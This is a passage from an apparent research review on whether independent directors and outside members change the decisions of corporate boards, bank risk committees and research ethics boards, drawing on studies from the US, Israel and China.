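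They then measured how much more likely a dismissal became when a company's performance fell. Call this increase A at companies that had to change their boards and B at similar companies that already complied. The estimated effect of the rules is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Subtracting the change in B removes anything that affected all companies alike, such as closer public scrutiny after the scandals. The table shows the results for a fall from beating the stock market by 23 percent to trailing it by 20 percent, which is the gap between companies a quarter of the way from the top and the bottom of the sample.

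| Rule | Companies not complying in 2001 | Increase in dismissal probability before the rule (A before) | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | 25% | 1.5 points | +2.4 points |
| Fully independent nominating committee | 69% | 1.7 points | +2 points |
| Fully independent audit committee | 31% | – | Not significant |
| Fully independent pay committee | 29% | – | Not significant |

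The first two effects are larger than the original response to poor performance. In absolute terms, 2.4 percentage points means about one extra dismissal for every 40 companies whose returns fall this far. The increase was greater at companies that had been further from an independent majority and at companies whose chief executive had sat on the nominating committee. Both patterns make it more likely that the new directors caused the change.

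Guo and Masulis also try to separate the effect of the board from that of the nominating committee. The committee's effect is easier to isolate, because many companies already had an independent majority but let insiders help choose directors. Of the roughly 300 companies without an independent majority, 95 percent also lacked an independent nominating committee, so only about 15 lacked the majority alone. The 2.4 points may therefore partly reflect a change in who picks the directors.

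### What investors lose when a director dies

*The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) studied sudden deaths of directors in the US from 1994 to 2007. The sample contained 229 deaths, 108 of them of independent directors, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). Share prices fell by an average of 0.85 percent after an independent director died. The average company in the study was worth $4 billion, so it would lose about $35 million in value.

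The loss seems to reflect the director's independence and not only their ability. In a 2008 draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen found no significant reaction to the deaths of insiders or of "gray" directors, who do not work for the company but have other ties to it. The published study also finds that independence has value after controlling for characteristics that a director carries from one board to another, such as skill and experience.

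Investors valued some independent directors more than others, though. A 2009 version by Nguyen and Nielsen reports a smaller fall in share value when the director who died had joined under the current chief executive or had served for a long time. In *Powerful Independent Directors*, only the deaths of directors with powerful positions in social networks reduced share values significantly. Companies with such directors also made fewer value-destroying acquisitions and held chief executives more accountable. The researchers think that well-connected directors have better information and more credibility when they challenge management. That is plausible, but investors may also have valued these directors for the customers or lenders they could bring, which requires no influence over the board's decisions.

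### Directors who join after the chief executive

A director can pass the stock exchanges' tests of independence and still owe her seat to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director co-opted if she joined the board after the chief executive took office, and define

co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors.

At about 1,200 listed American companies a year between 1996 and 2010, an average of 69 percent of directors were independent, but 47 percent were co-opted, meaning they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Co-opted independent directors made up 35 percent of the average board, and independent directors who had been there before the chief executive made up 34 percent. By this measure, about half of the independent directors had a reason to be loyal to the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

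At a company with average co-option, poor share returns made a dismissal noticeably more likely. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, at about 79 percent of the board, the link between returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker. It nearly disappeared when the whole board was co-opted. Each standard deviation of co-option was also associated with 7 percent higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, with no sign that the pay depended more on results. The ordinary measure of independence did little to explain dismissals or pay. Boards with more independent directors who predated the chief executive tended to dismiss more often after poor performance and to pay less, while boards with more co-opted independent directors tended to dismiss less often and pay more.

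These are mostly correlations. Co-option rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, and a board may have good reason to be more patient with one who has stayed for ten years. Coles and colleagues therefore also tested only the part of co-option that tenure does not explain. The results were similar, although one version of the dismissal result was no longer statistically significant. Their definition of dismissal is also crude because it counts every chief executive who leaves before 60.

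Companies that lacked an independent majority mostly complied with the 2003 listing rules by adding directors under the sitting chief executive, which increased co-option. Coles and colleagues use this increase as a test and find, by and large, that co-option still weakened supervision. Yet Guo and Masulis find that the same kind of company became readier to dismiss its chief executive. Both findings can be right, because the reform had other effects that may have outweighed the extra co-option. It also removed chief executives from nominating committees, so a chief executive may have had little say in choosing a director who joined in 2005, even though her appointment date makes her count as co-opted. The date is only a proxy for who chose the director. By this measure, every external member at the Bank of England who arrived after the Governor would count as co-opted, although the Chancellor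 appoints them.

Newer work has extended the idea to other decisions. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, associate co-opted boards with stronger takeover defences, higher executive pay and poor financial performance. By contrast, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds more innovation at companies with co-opted directors, mainly independent ones. Its explanation is that a chief executive who does not fear dismissal after one bad year can pursue risky research. The two papers differ on whether co-option is good for a company, but both suggest that it matters who was chief executive when a director joined.

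### Why a tougher board may learn less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued that making a board more independent can make it less effective. A board both advises and supervises the chief executive, and it needs his information for both. Sharing information gets him better advice, but it also makes it easier for the board to overrule him, which a more independent board is more likely to do. Beyond some level of independence, he prefers to withhold information, and the board then advises badly and has less to go on when it supervises.

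A simplified example with invented numbers shows where that point lies. Suppose the chief executive values good advice at 3 and his favourite plan at 10. He shares his information if the chance that an informed board will block the plan is below 30 percent. A friendly board that would block it 20 percent of the time gets the information and blocks one plan in five. A tougher board that would block it half the time gets nothing from him. If that board has no other source and approves what it cannot judge, it blocks no plans, so the friendlier board has more influence.

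The argument depends on the chief executive controlling the information. A board that can learn the same facts from an auditor, a risk manager or the share price can be informed without being friendly to the chief executive. Duchin and colleagues' results fit this, since outsiders helped where information was easy to get, though the results do not show that managers actually withheld anything. Dismissals also fit, because a board can see that the share price has collapsed without the chief executive's help.

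*The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* raises the possibility that independence rules may also unintentionally give independent directors fewer chances to question managers, because these directors spend more of their time on committees from which the rules exclude managers.

### Bank risk committees

Banks offer a closer parallel to a safety committee, because a bank's board has to judge technical risks that its own staff measure. The 2008 financial crisis also showed which banks had taken too much risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of the risk management function at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that later caused large losses, and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In the published version,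 which covers 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year predicted a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets in the next.

The comparison is observational, and a bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its risk managers and sell its riskiest securities without the first causing the second. The score also describes a function that employees run, so it is better evidence for the value of internal controls than of outside directors.

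Research on the outside directors themselves is less encouraging. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the financial crisis, and performed slightly better before it but much worse during it. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that among 200 German cooperative banks, more financial expertise on the supervisory board went with more risk and no better performance. However, an earlier version of the American study, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that banks with a larger share of independent directors had lower market-based measures of risk.

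Banks that planned to take more risk may have recruited experts to help them, so it would be wrong to conclude that directors without expertise are safer. But if the experts did affect decisions, they seem to have supported the risk-taking. Expertise helps directors judge a risk but doesn't make them want less of it. They answer to shareholders, who receive the profits of a successful gamble but share the losses of a failed one with creditors and taxpayers.

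In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of the board. Balasubramanyan and colleagues, in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, suggest that this might change nothing if banks treat the requirement as a nuisance and comply only formally. They compared banks just above and below the size threshold, and compared banks that had to create a committee with banks that already had one. Neither comparison showed that the requirement reduced risk.

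Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, reach the same conclusion about banks that were legally required to act. Of the 61 large banks in their sample, 24 already had a risk committee in 2006, but these banks were no less risky and performed no better than the others during the crisis. Among banks that voluntarily created a committee before 2010, bad loans were lower by 0.25 percent of assets where half of the members had relevant expertise than where none did, a large difference when the average was about 0.5 percent. Returns were also higher relative to risk. The evidence that voluntary committees reduced risk in general is mixed, since banks with them had fewer extreme losses but more volatile share prices.

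The good results for expert risk committees do not necessarily contradict Minton and colleagues, who measured expertise among all independent directors. A bank that voluntarily puts experts on a risk committee probably wants them to look for problems, so it might have had fewer bad loans even without the committee.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The chairs dealt directly with the chief risk officer, usually the senior employee responsible for measuring risk, without going through the chief executive. The researchers conclude that the committees are active monitors and not rubber stamps. The interviews show that the chairs had their own source of information, which a tough board needs in Adams and Ferreira's argument. They are weaker evidence of influence, because few chairs would describe their own committee as a rubber stamp.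 The chairs rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Low disagreement could mean that managers had already adjusted their proposals or that the committee seldom objected. Regulatory matters took up about half of the committees' meeting time, which left less for risks that no regulator had asked about.

A committee might also improve decisions without lowering a bank's overall risk. As Stulz and colleagues point out, a board that trusts its risk figures may reasonably let the bank take more risk. The studies of Dodd-Frank therefore show that compulsory committees did not make banks safer on average, but not whether they changed particular loans or trades.

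### Which decisions composition changes

The best evidence that independent directors change a decision comes from dismissals of poorly performing chief executives. The board makes that decision itself, it has independent information from the share price, and the chief executive cannot draft the proposal. Guo and Masulis cite further support from Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis, who used differences in the local supply of qualified candidates to estimate the effect of independent directors. They found that, outside the largest quarter of companies, independent directors led to more dismissals after poor performance and to better company performance.

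The same listing rules do not seem to have reduced executive pay, although many people expected independent pay committees to do so. According to Guo and Masulis, a re-examination by Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan found that an independent board had no effect on the chief executive's total pay, and that companies forced to adopt an independent pay committee raised it. The increase may not mean that supervision failed, because a chief executive who is easier to dismiss can demand more pay for the risk.

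The evidence on investment is weaker still. Coles and colleagues found that capital spending was 10 percent higher when the whole board was co-opted than when none was, but the result disappeared when they compared companies within the same industry instead of following each company over time. In banking, where management produces most of the information about risk, a compulsory committee did not measurably change how much risk the bank took.

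## What happens when an outside director objects?

Few companies disclose their board minutes or their directors' votes. Interviews are easier to get, but directors may forget what happened or exaggerate their part in it. Most of the direct evidence on how directors oppose management comes from Israel, where researchers obtained the minutes of eleven boards, and China, where listed companies must disclose dissenting votes.

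### What the minutes of eleven boards record

In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied uncensored minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government owned either about half or all of the shares. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, over one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Directors discussed 2,459 issues and made a decision on 1,422 of them. Government ministers choose these companies' directors. The chief executives are not allowed to be directors, but they attended almost every meeting.

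The directors departed from the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5 percent of decisions, or about 35 times, and more than half of these departures were partial. Management presented a single option 99 percent of the time. But the directors asked for more information on 270 issues, and on 228 they took the initiative, for example by amending a proposal or writing a new policy. At 63 percent of meetings, they departed from a proposal, asked for more information or took the initiative at least once.

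Not every objection changed a decision. At one company, management asked the board to approve its policy on company cars. A director persuaded the board to compare the policy with those of other companies, and the board then wrote a new one, which the company adopted. That is fairly clear influence, though over a minor matter. At another company, the board refused to approve a costly early retirement plan until it learned which employees would qualify, then approved the plan at the next meeting after getting the answer. A different board approved a similar plan almost at once, after the chief executive gave a single figure for the cost without explaining what it included. The board that asked for details was better informed, but both plans went ahead.

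The boards were most active on audits, contracts and staff matters. On business issues they departed from the chief executive's proposal only 1 percent of the time. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

The minutes also record disagreements that did not show up in the votes. Two boards thought their chief executives' proposed budgets were much too high. One board made its chief executive prepare a new budget with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his budget.

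Boards can also exert influence that the public never sees. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were about to, and at least two of the departures looked voluntary but were not. In one case, directors told a chief executive several times that he was not the right person for the job. He found another post, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Studies that identify dismissals from news reports, as Guo and Masulis did, probably miss cases like this.

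Boards were less active at meetings with a larger share of outside directors. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach estimate that when the share was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the board would take the initiative were about 9 percent lower, the odds that it would ask for information were 14 percent lower, and the odds that it would depart from the chief executive's proposal were 11 percent lower. This runs against the expectation that outsiders are the ones who ask questions. But the chief executive was not a director, so the outsiders are probably being compared with ministry officials and employees' representatives, who may have known the company better. The study covered only eleven companies, so the result could also reflect other differences between them.

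### Who votes against management in China

China required listed companies to fill at least a third of their board seats with independent directors by mid-2003. Critics had already dismissed such directors as "flower vases", according to *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018). Since 2004 the securities regulator has made companies disclose which directors did not support a proposal, and why.

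Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2014), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected the votes of independent directors in China from 2004 to 2011. They count abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour. Independent directors dissented on 770 proposals, at about 0.6 percent of all board meetings. Only 5.8 percent of them ever dissented, and on 541 of the 770 proposals only one did. Kim and Lee (2018) studied individual votes disclosed by 100 large Korean companies, but the Chinese records cover two whole stock exchanges.

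Jiang and colleagues studied who dissents by comparing independent directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies cannot explain the results. The average probability of dissent on these proposals was 34 percent. It was about 3 percentage points lower for a director ten years older than a colleague, and 5 to 6 points lower for a first-term director. Independent directors in China may serve for at most six years, usually as two terms, so dissenting in the second term does not put reappointment at risk.

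Lawyers were the most likely to dissent and the heads of other companies the least. Directors with more press coverage or more board seats also dissented more. Those who came from the same town as the company's leaders, or had worked or studied with them, dissented less.

Most of these differences were smaller when the researchers compared directors at different companies, including companies where nobody dissented, and the difference between first and second terms almost disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that managers are less likely to propose something that would harm outside shareholders if most of the independent directors are inclined to object. That would be anticipatory influence, though the evidence is indirect.

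A sense of obligation may also keep directors quiet. Khanna and Ma, in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that Chinese independent directors dissented more when they had weaker social ties to the chair and when the company was performing badly. In the version published in 2016, dissent was concentrated after the chair who had appointed the director had left, and in the director's last 60 days on the board. Directors owe less to a chair who didn't appoint them, and those about to leave have little to lose by offending the chair. But a serious disagreement may itself make a director leave, which could also explain the dissent in the last 60 days.

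*Courtesy calls for reciprocity* examined directors whom companies appointed before they had the qualification the regulator requires. These directors were less likely to dissent, especially once they had qualified. Their companies disclosed less and showed more signs that insiders were enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense. The companies may have deliberately chosen undemanding directors, but that would also make the directors' independence doubtful.

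### What dissent changes if the proposal passes

Chinese boards passed 92 percent of the 770 proposals on which an independent director dissented. All of the company's independent directors dissented on 107 of these proposals, and 65 of the 107 failed. Those 65 were nearly all of the rejections, so boards hardly ever rejected a proposal when only some of the independent directors dissented.

Independent directors can block proposals even though they usually hold only about a third of the seats, perhaps partly because directors with a conflict of interest cannot vote. When all the independent directors opposed a proposal, it most often concerned a related-party transaction, which is a deal between the company and its owners or their other businesses. With the conflicted directors excluded, the independent ones would hold a larger share of the votes.

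Jiang and colleagues argue that dissent works mainly by informing people outside the boardroom. In the month of a dissent, newspapers published about four times as many articles as usual on the company and the disputed issue. Over the 21 trading days around the announcement, the company's share price fell by 1.5 to 2 percent relative to the market. The fall was 3 to 3.5 percent at companies with few institutional investors, whose shareholders had fewer other sources of information.

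Lenders and regulators also reacted. New bank loans normally equalled about 27 percent of a company's assets, but in the year after a dissent they fell by 6.5 percentage points compared with similar companies. The probability that the regulator or a stock exchange would penalise the company, normally 6.5 percent, rose by 5.8 percentage points. In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of the company Ha Ci opposed transactions that its controlling shareholders had initiated. The regulator cited their dissent when it opened an investigation, and later penalised the company and its chair.

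News coverage rose sharply in the same month as the dissent, which is good evidence that dissent attracted attention. Whether dissent caused the banks and regulators to act is less certain. The comparison companies were of similar size and in the same industry, but companies with dissenting directors were already less profitable and did more business with related parties, so banks might have reduced their lending anyway. Some directors may also have dissented because they expected an investigation. Jiang and colleagues accept that both explanations probably play a part, but they note that dissent almost always led the regulator to investigate, so it at least affected when penalties came.

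A dissent could therefore have large consequences without changing the decision at issue, and it could discourage the company from making similar decisions later. Guaranteeing loans for subsidiaries and affiliates is a common way for companies to move money out of reach of other shareholders. In the year after a dissent, the loans guaranteed this way fell by 5.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.7 percent of equity. Managers may have become more careful, or banks may have stopped accepting the guarantees.

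### Do dissenters gain or lose seats?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that directors who dissent eventually benefit, but Du and colleagues conclude that they don't. Du and colleagues studied the opinions that Chinese independent directors must publish on important decisions, not their votes. Of 10,142 opinions between 2005 and 2010, only 138 were objections, reservations or refusals to give an opinion.

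| | Jiang and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of dissent | Vote against, or abstention | Published opinion that is not fully favourable |
| Main comparison | Colleagues on the same board | Directors with favourable opinions, mostly at other companies |
| Seat at the company | 11.1% of dissenters resigned early, against 7.1% of colleagues | 46% of dissenters still had the seat two years later, against 58% of others |
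| Other seats | 0.14 more new seats within three years | Total seats fell by 0.25 on average, against 0.14 for others |

In both studies, dissenters were more likely to leave the board on which they had dissented. However, Jiang and colleagues' draft also reports that 56 percent of dissenters and 47 percent of non-dissenters won reappointment. These figures contradict the draft's argument that dissent puts reappointment at risk, and they may have been swapped.

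The disagreement about other board seats is smaller than it looks. Jiang and colleagues count new seats separately from lost ones, while Du and colleagues measure the change in a director's total. A director who lost one seat after objecting and gained another elsewhere would count as a success in the first study and as unchanged in the second. When Jiang and colleagues combined gains and losses, dissenters had a small net loss, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Du and colleagues also found some evidence that dissenters were more likely to keep their existing seats at other companies, unless a controlling shareholder dominated those companies.

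Comparing dissenters with colleagues on the same board is fairer, because a company's troubles can damage the careers of all its directors. Still, a gain of 0.14 seats is only about one extra seat for every seven dissenters. Only little-known directors gained significantly more seats, and they were also more likely than well-known ones to lose the seat they had. The evidence doesn't show that companies generally reward dissent or that dissent ruins a director's career.

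Directors may also suffer for failing to object if somebody is watching them. In a Chinese pilot scheme, a quasi-official investor held a small number of shares in some companies and could question how they were run. Yuan and Zou found in *Governance by One Lot Shares* that independent directors at these companies increased their dissenting votes relative to directors elsewhere. Insiders also took less from the companies. Independent directors lost board seats after the investor questioned them.

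### Higher penalties made directors leave

A director who has objected on the record is less likely to be punished if the company turns out to have broken the law. When Chinese regulators penalised companies, they also penalised 42 percent of the independent directors. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent on a related proposal reduced a director's risk to 27 percent. In June 2004 both independent directors of Xinjiang Tunhe, a company that had published a false annual report, resigned. The regulator later punished all the company's directors, including one of the two who had resigned, except for the other, Houwen Du, who had objected at board meetings that April.

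Higher penalties might therefore produce more dissent, and China's revised Securities Law, which took effect in March 2020, provides a test. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exodus*, calculate that the law raised the penalties for directors of companies that misreport their finances 17-fold. They argue that a board seat is therefore worth keeping only if the probability of punishment falls to a seventeenth of its previous level.

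Ignoring prestige and other benefits, a seat is worth keeping if

pay > probability of punishment × penalty.

An independent director in Jiang and colleagues' sample earned about 50,000 yuan a year. The regulator once fined an independent director of a department store company 100,000 yuan after an accounting scandal. At that level, the pay is worth the risk if the annual probability of punishment is below 50 percent. If the fine rises to 1.7 million yuan, the probability must be below 3 percent.

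Objecting would not remove enough of this risk. If it still reduced a director's chance of punishment by about a third, as in the earlier data, her expected fine would be about eleven times what a silent director faced under the old law (17 × 27/42). If she can't find out whether the accounts are honest, or can't persuade the board to correct them, resigning may be the only reasonable response.

Directors resigned more often. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* finds that the increase was largest at companies more likely to misreport and among directors more concerned about their reputations. Many resignations followed dissent over financial reporting, so some directors seem to have objected first and left when that failed. Their replacements' characteristics suggest they were less able to supervise management. The companies most in need of scrutiny may therefore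 have ended up with weaker directors.

A resignation can still be useful as a warning. Share prices fell when directors resigned, especially at companies with a higher risk of misreporting. An earlier study of China's listed companies, which the Shanghai business school CEIBS describes in *Jumping off the Sinking Ship*, found that performance worsened after independent directors left early but not after they completed their six years. Those who left early probably saw the trouble coming. But outsiders learn less from a resignation than from a dissent, because a director who resigns doesn't have to identify the proposal they opposed.

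Companies and regulators later softened the law's effect. Yang reports that three times as many companies bought liability insurance for their directors, even though it had become much more expensive. Two years after the law passed, a regulation exempted independent directors from penalties in various circumstances. According to Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms*, further rules took effect in September 2023, which the regulator said would match directors' responsibilities more closely to their rights.

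The Chinese experience suggests that liability encourages directors to object only if objecting substantially protects them and they can get the information they need to know when to object. Otherwise, a higher penalty mainly gives careful people a reason to leave the board or refuse to join it.

### Would this happen outside China?

Dissent is probably rarer on Chinese boards than on many others. Khanna and Ma suspect that China's rate is a lower bound, because companies that must disclose dissent try harder to settle disagreements before the vote. The Israeli boards, which did not publish their votes, were not unanimous on 2.5 percent of decisions. That might be as many as 9 percent of meetings, compared with 0.6 percent in China, although the Israeli figure includes dissent by any director, not only independent ones.

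The 92 percent pass rate for disputed proposals is also weak evidence about boards with a majority of outsiders, which most companies listed in New York must have. Chinese independent directors are usually a minority facing a controlling shareholder. The state or a state-owned enterprise controlled 63 percent of listed companies in 2004 and about 45 percent in 2011. Where outsiders have enough votes to defeat a proposal, management has more reason to negotiate with them beforehand, so outsiders should lose recorded votes less often.

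How career incentives affect dissent depends on who controls reappointment. Jiang and colleagues argue that second-term directors in China dissented more because they no longer needed management's approval. At the Bank of England, where the Chancellor reappoints external members, the hope of another term seems to have encouraged dissent instead. Both results are consistent with members trying to please whoever can reappoint them, so the finding that second-term members dissent more should apply only to bodies whose insiders control reappointment.

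Chinese dissenters can exert influence through investors, banks and regulators because their dissents are published. If a body keeps its votes confidential, a dissent informs only the people in the room and anyone entitled to see the minutes. Someone must also be able to act on a published dissent. In China, the regulator could investigate, banks could refuse loans and shareholders could sell. If an organisation has no regulator or investors able to act on the warning, a dissenter on its oversight body would have to rely on persuading her colleagues.

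## Do outside and lay members change what research ethics boards approve?

Research ethics boards usually meet in private and do not publish votes, so an outside member who objects to a study has to persuade the other members. In the United States, these boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs). An IRB reads the study plan, called the protocol, and the consent form that participants will sign. It can approve the study as it stands, ask for changes, postpone ("table") it, or reject it. Research covered by the federal rules cannot start without the board's approval.

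American boards have had outside members for decades, but very little research has examined whether those members change anything. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies of who sits on ethics boards and what expertise they have. Most were surveys or interviews, and few were about how membership affects decisions. Most of the evidence on outside members is about how much they speak, what they speak about, and whether they feel heard.

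### Two requirements that one person can meet

The federal rule on membership, 45 CFR 46.107, sets a minimum of five members, according to slides from HHS, the US health department. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution, and at least one must be someone whose main concerns lie outside science. The unaffiliated member cannot be a close relative of an affiliated person either. The two requirements cover different people:

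| | Scientist | Non-scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated | A physician at the hospital: meets neither requirement | The hospital's lawyer: meets the non-scientist requirement |
| Unaffiliated | A retired professor from elsewhere: meets the unaffiliated requirement | A local schoolteacher: meets both |

Only the people in the bottom row are outsiders. The hospital's lawyer may read a consent form much as a patient would, but she depends on the hospital for her salary. The retired professor doesn't depend on it for his income, though he may see research as the hospital's scientists do.

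Boards tend to call both outside and lay members "community members", and much of the research also treats them as one group. *Expert tips for retaining community members*, a 2014 article for people who run these boards, describes the rule as requiring one "non-affiliated, non-scientist member". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, decided that one person can fill both roles. A board of fifteen can therefore comply with a single outsider, if that person is also a lay person. It can also comply with a retired scientist from outside and a lawyer on staff, even though neither is both an outsider and a lay person.

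Some community members are barely outsiders. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining the Ochsner health system's board as a member of the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist. He had once worked at Ochsner and had submitted his own studies to its board. In *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman quotes a woman who had been her board's administrator and later its chair. She stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a research company whose protocols the board reviewed.

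The non-scientist has one formal power that the unaffiliated member may lack. At Ohio State University (2021), as at other institutions under the federal rules, a full board meeting cannot begin unless a non-scientist is present. The rules do not require an unaffiliated member to attend, so a board can lawfully meet without one if an employee serves as its non-scientist.

### What they talk about in meetings

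The best direct evidence comes from a project that recorded 20 board meetings at large medical research centres. In *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) analysed the 17 meetings that unaffiliated members attended, which suggests that no unaffiliated member attended the other three. They also interviewed 15 of the unaffiliated members and 152 other members and staff.

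Boards usually assign each protocol to one or more reviewers, who study it closely and present it to the others. Community members were seldom the primary reviewer and were hesitant to take on the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. They raised confidentiality more often than other reviewers did.

Community members played a markedly greater part when they had not been assigned a protocol to review, and they concentrated on what the consent form disclosed. The comparison is presumably with other members who had no assignment, who tend to contribute little. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at eight of the centres and found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed a great deal and everyone else very little. They suggest that smaller boards could do the work equally well. That doesn't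 follow if the silent members affect what the reviewers prepare, which recordings of meetings cannot show.

Assigning protocols mainly to scientists before the meeting therefore reduces the outsiders' part in the discussion. A lay member interviewed for the same project described this practice with some approval. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), a poster of early findings, quotes the member as saying that people who "really should not be primary reviewers" become secondary reviewers. The member lists lay people, pharmacists, lawyers and nurses.

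The attention to confidentiality is slightly puzzling, because a survey by Rothstein and Phuong, cited by Klitzman, found that unaffiliated members were less likely than physicians and nurses to call privacy and confidentiality very important to them personally. Unaffiliated members may raise confidentiality in meetings because they can discuss it without medical training. If so, their choice of topics reflects what they feel able to talk about as well as what worries them.

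Lidz and colleagues conclude that community members mostly provided a non-scientific view of the protocol and consent form, more than they represented the community. An employee without scientific training could do much of that, so the recordings are better evidence that lay readers are useful than that outsiders are. The recordings also measure only participation, and the published findings do not include a count of studies that changed because a community member spoke.

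### How outsiders end up with the consent form

For a 2003 study, Sengupta and Lo interviewed 32 unaffiliated or non-scientist members of 11 medical boards in 2000. According to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, 94 percent reported positive experiences with the scientists on their boards, but 88 percent had occasionally felt disrespected or intimidated. Only seven of the 32 had received a formal orientation, which could be as little as an hour's conversation with the chair and the administrator. Most believed they made a real contribution, particularly by making consent forms clearer.

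Twenty-three of the interviewees held graduate or professional degrees, and the interviewees had served for more than eight years on average. The sample probably leaves out the worst experiences, since the researchers contacted more than 20 boards but got access to 11, and they did not interview members who had quit early.

One member, who had a research background and knew something about the drug being studied, recalled asking whether anyone had checked if two adverse events were related to patients not following instructions. He said the others looked at him as if he had "just landed from Krypton" and went on with their conversation. His question was about the safety data rather than the wording of a form. This is one man's memory of one meeting, but it suggests that training outsiders in the science may not be enough if their colleagues don't expect scientific questions from them.

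*Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008), a survey of the NIH's own boards, gives a more positive picture of the same division of labour. It surveyed 28 non-scientists and 135 scientists, with response rates of 89 and 62 percent respectively. Nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists thought reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. They also said that they contributed actively to decisions and that other members listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (2023). The sample was tiny and included non-scientists who worked for the NIH. Even so, members can feel respected while having little to do with most of the review.

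Bruce Gordon, who chairs a board at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, complains in *Nurture input from community members* that these members "get shunted" into tasks like the consent form because others assume they will be good at them. Community members also narrow their own role by deferring to colleagues. One at the University of Utah says she relies on her colleagues to do their jobs well so that she can trust their reviews. Scientists defer too. A reviewer quoted on the 2009 poster says that if the NIH has already approved a protocol for funding, "we do pretty much say yeah", because good minds have looked at it, so an outsider who trusts that reviewer is in effect trusting the funder.

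### Consent forms, study designs and approvals

An outside or lay member could change the consent form, the design of the study, or the decision to approve it. The evidence is best for the consent form. Observers heard community members discuss it, and members in two surveys described it as their main duty or contribution. Some chairs act on what community members say. One told Klitzman, "If the consent form isn't clear, it'll get tabled," and said that his board gives extra weight to community members' opinions on whether to postpone a protocol or ask for a minor revision.

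Lay members therefore probably have some effect on consent forms. But none of these studies compared the forms before and after review, or examined what the board would have requested without its lay member. Other members might have noticed the same problems. One reviewer in the recording project imagines their mother reading each form and asks whether she would understand the risks. Klitzman's chair doubted that doctors could do this well, because they know what all the words mean.

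A clearer consent form can matter a great deal to someone who reads it and decides not to take part, but it doesn't make the study any less risky for those who do.

There is much less evidence that outside and lay members change study design. Klitzman found that some boards make community members primary reviewers, and he includes comments on protocol design among their contributions. Tumilty and colleagues found that most lay members rely heavily on the scientists for everything except the consent form. A few of Klitzman's interviewees described occasions when community members' input had been very important, but his paper does not show how often this input altered a study's design.

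None of this research shows that outside members change whether a study goes ahead, and their votes rarely could. Suppose a board of fifteen has one outsider, and each of the other fourteen has a 90 percent chance of voting to approve (an invented figure). Those fourteen would split evenly, leaving the decision to the outsider, about once in 6,000 protocols. Outsiders could still stop a study by persuading other members or asking for more information, but no one has counted how often that happens.

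Research on community consultation found no sign of such effects either. When patients in an emergency cannot give consent, US rules allow some research without it if the researchers first consult the community. None of the 11 board members interviewed for *Exception From Informed Consent* recalled a consultation that led the board to change or refuse a study. Consultation is different from membership, and researchers may have fixed obvious problems before they consulted anyone. But none of the interviewees used specific criteria to judge the results of a consultation, so it is hard to see what result would have led to a refusal.

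Community members can also make research more acceptable without changing it. The chair who postponed unclear protocols also praised clergy on his board for telling their congregations about its studies and helping to recruit participants. Klitzman objects that this is not the purpose of the rules and could create a conflict of interest. A minister who recommends a study to his congregation lends it his credibility and may find it harder to criticise the next one.

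### Does an undefined role leave them with nothing to add?

The federal rule defines these members by what they are not, as Klitzman points out, and doesn't specify what they should contribute or whom they should represent. Some critics conclude that the members make no distinctive contribution, or make one only by luck. A board that doesn't know what it wants from a community member can't recruit for it, so it finds people by word of mouth, often retired professionals who think much as the existing members do. It also can't train them for a job it hasn't described. The new member looks for something useful to do and settles on the consent form, the one document written for people like her.

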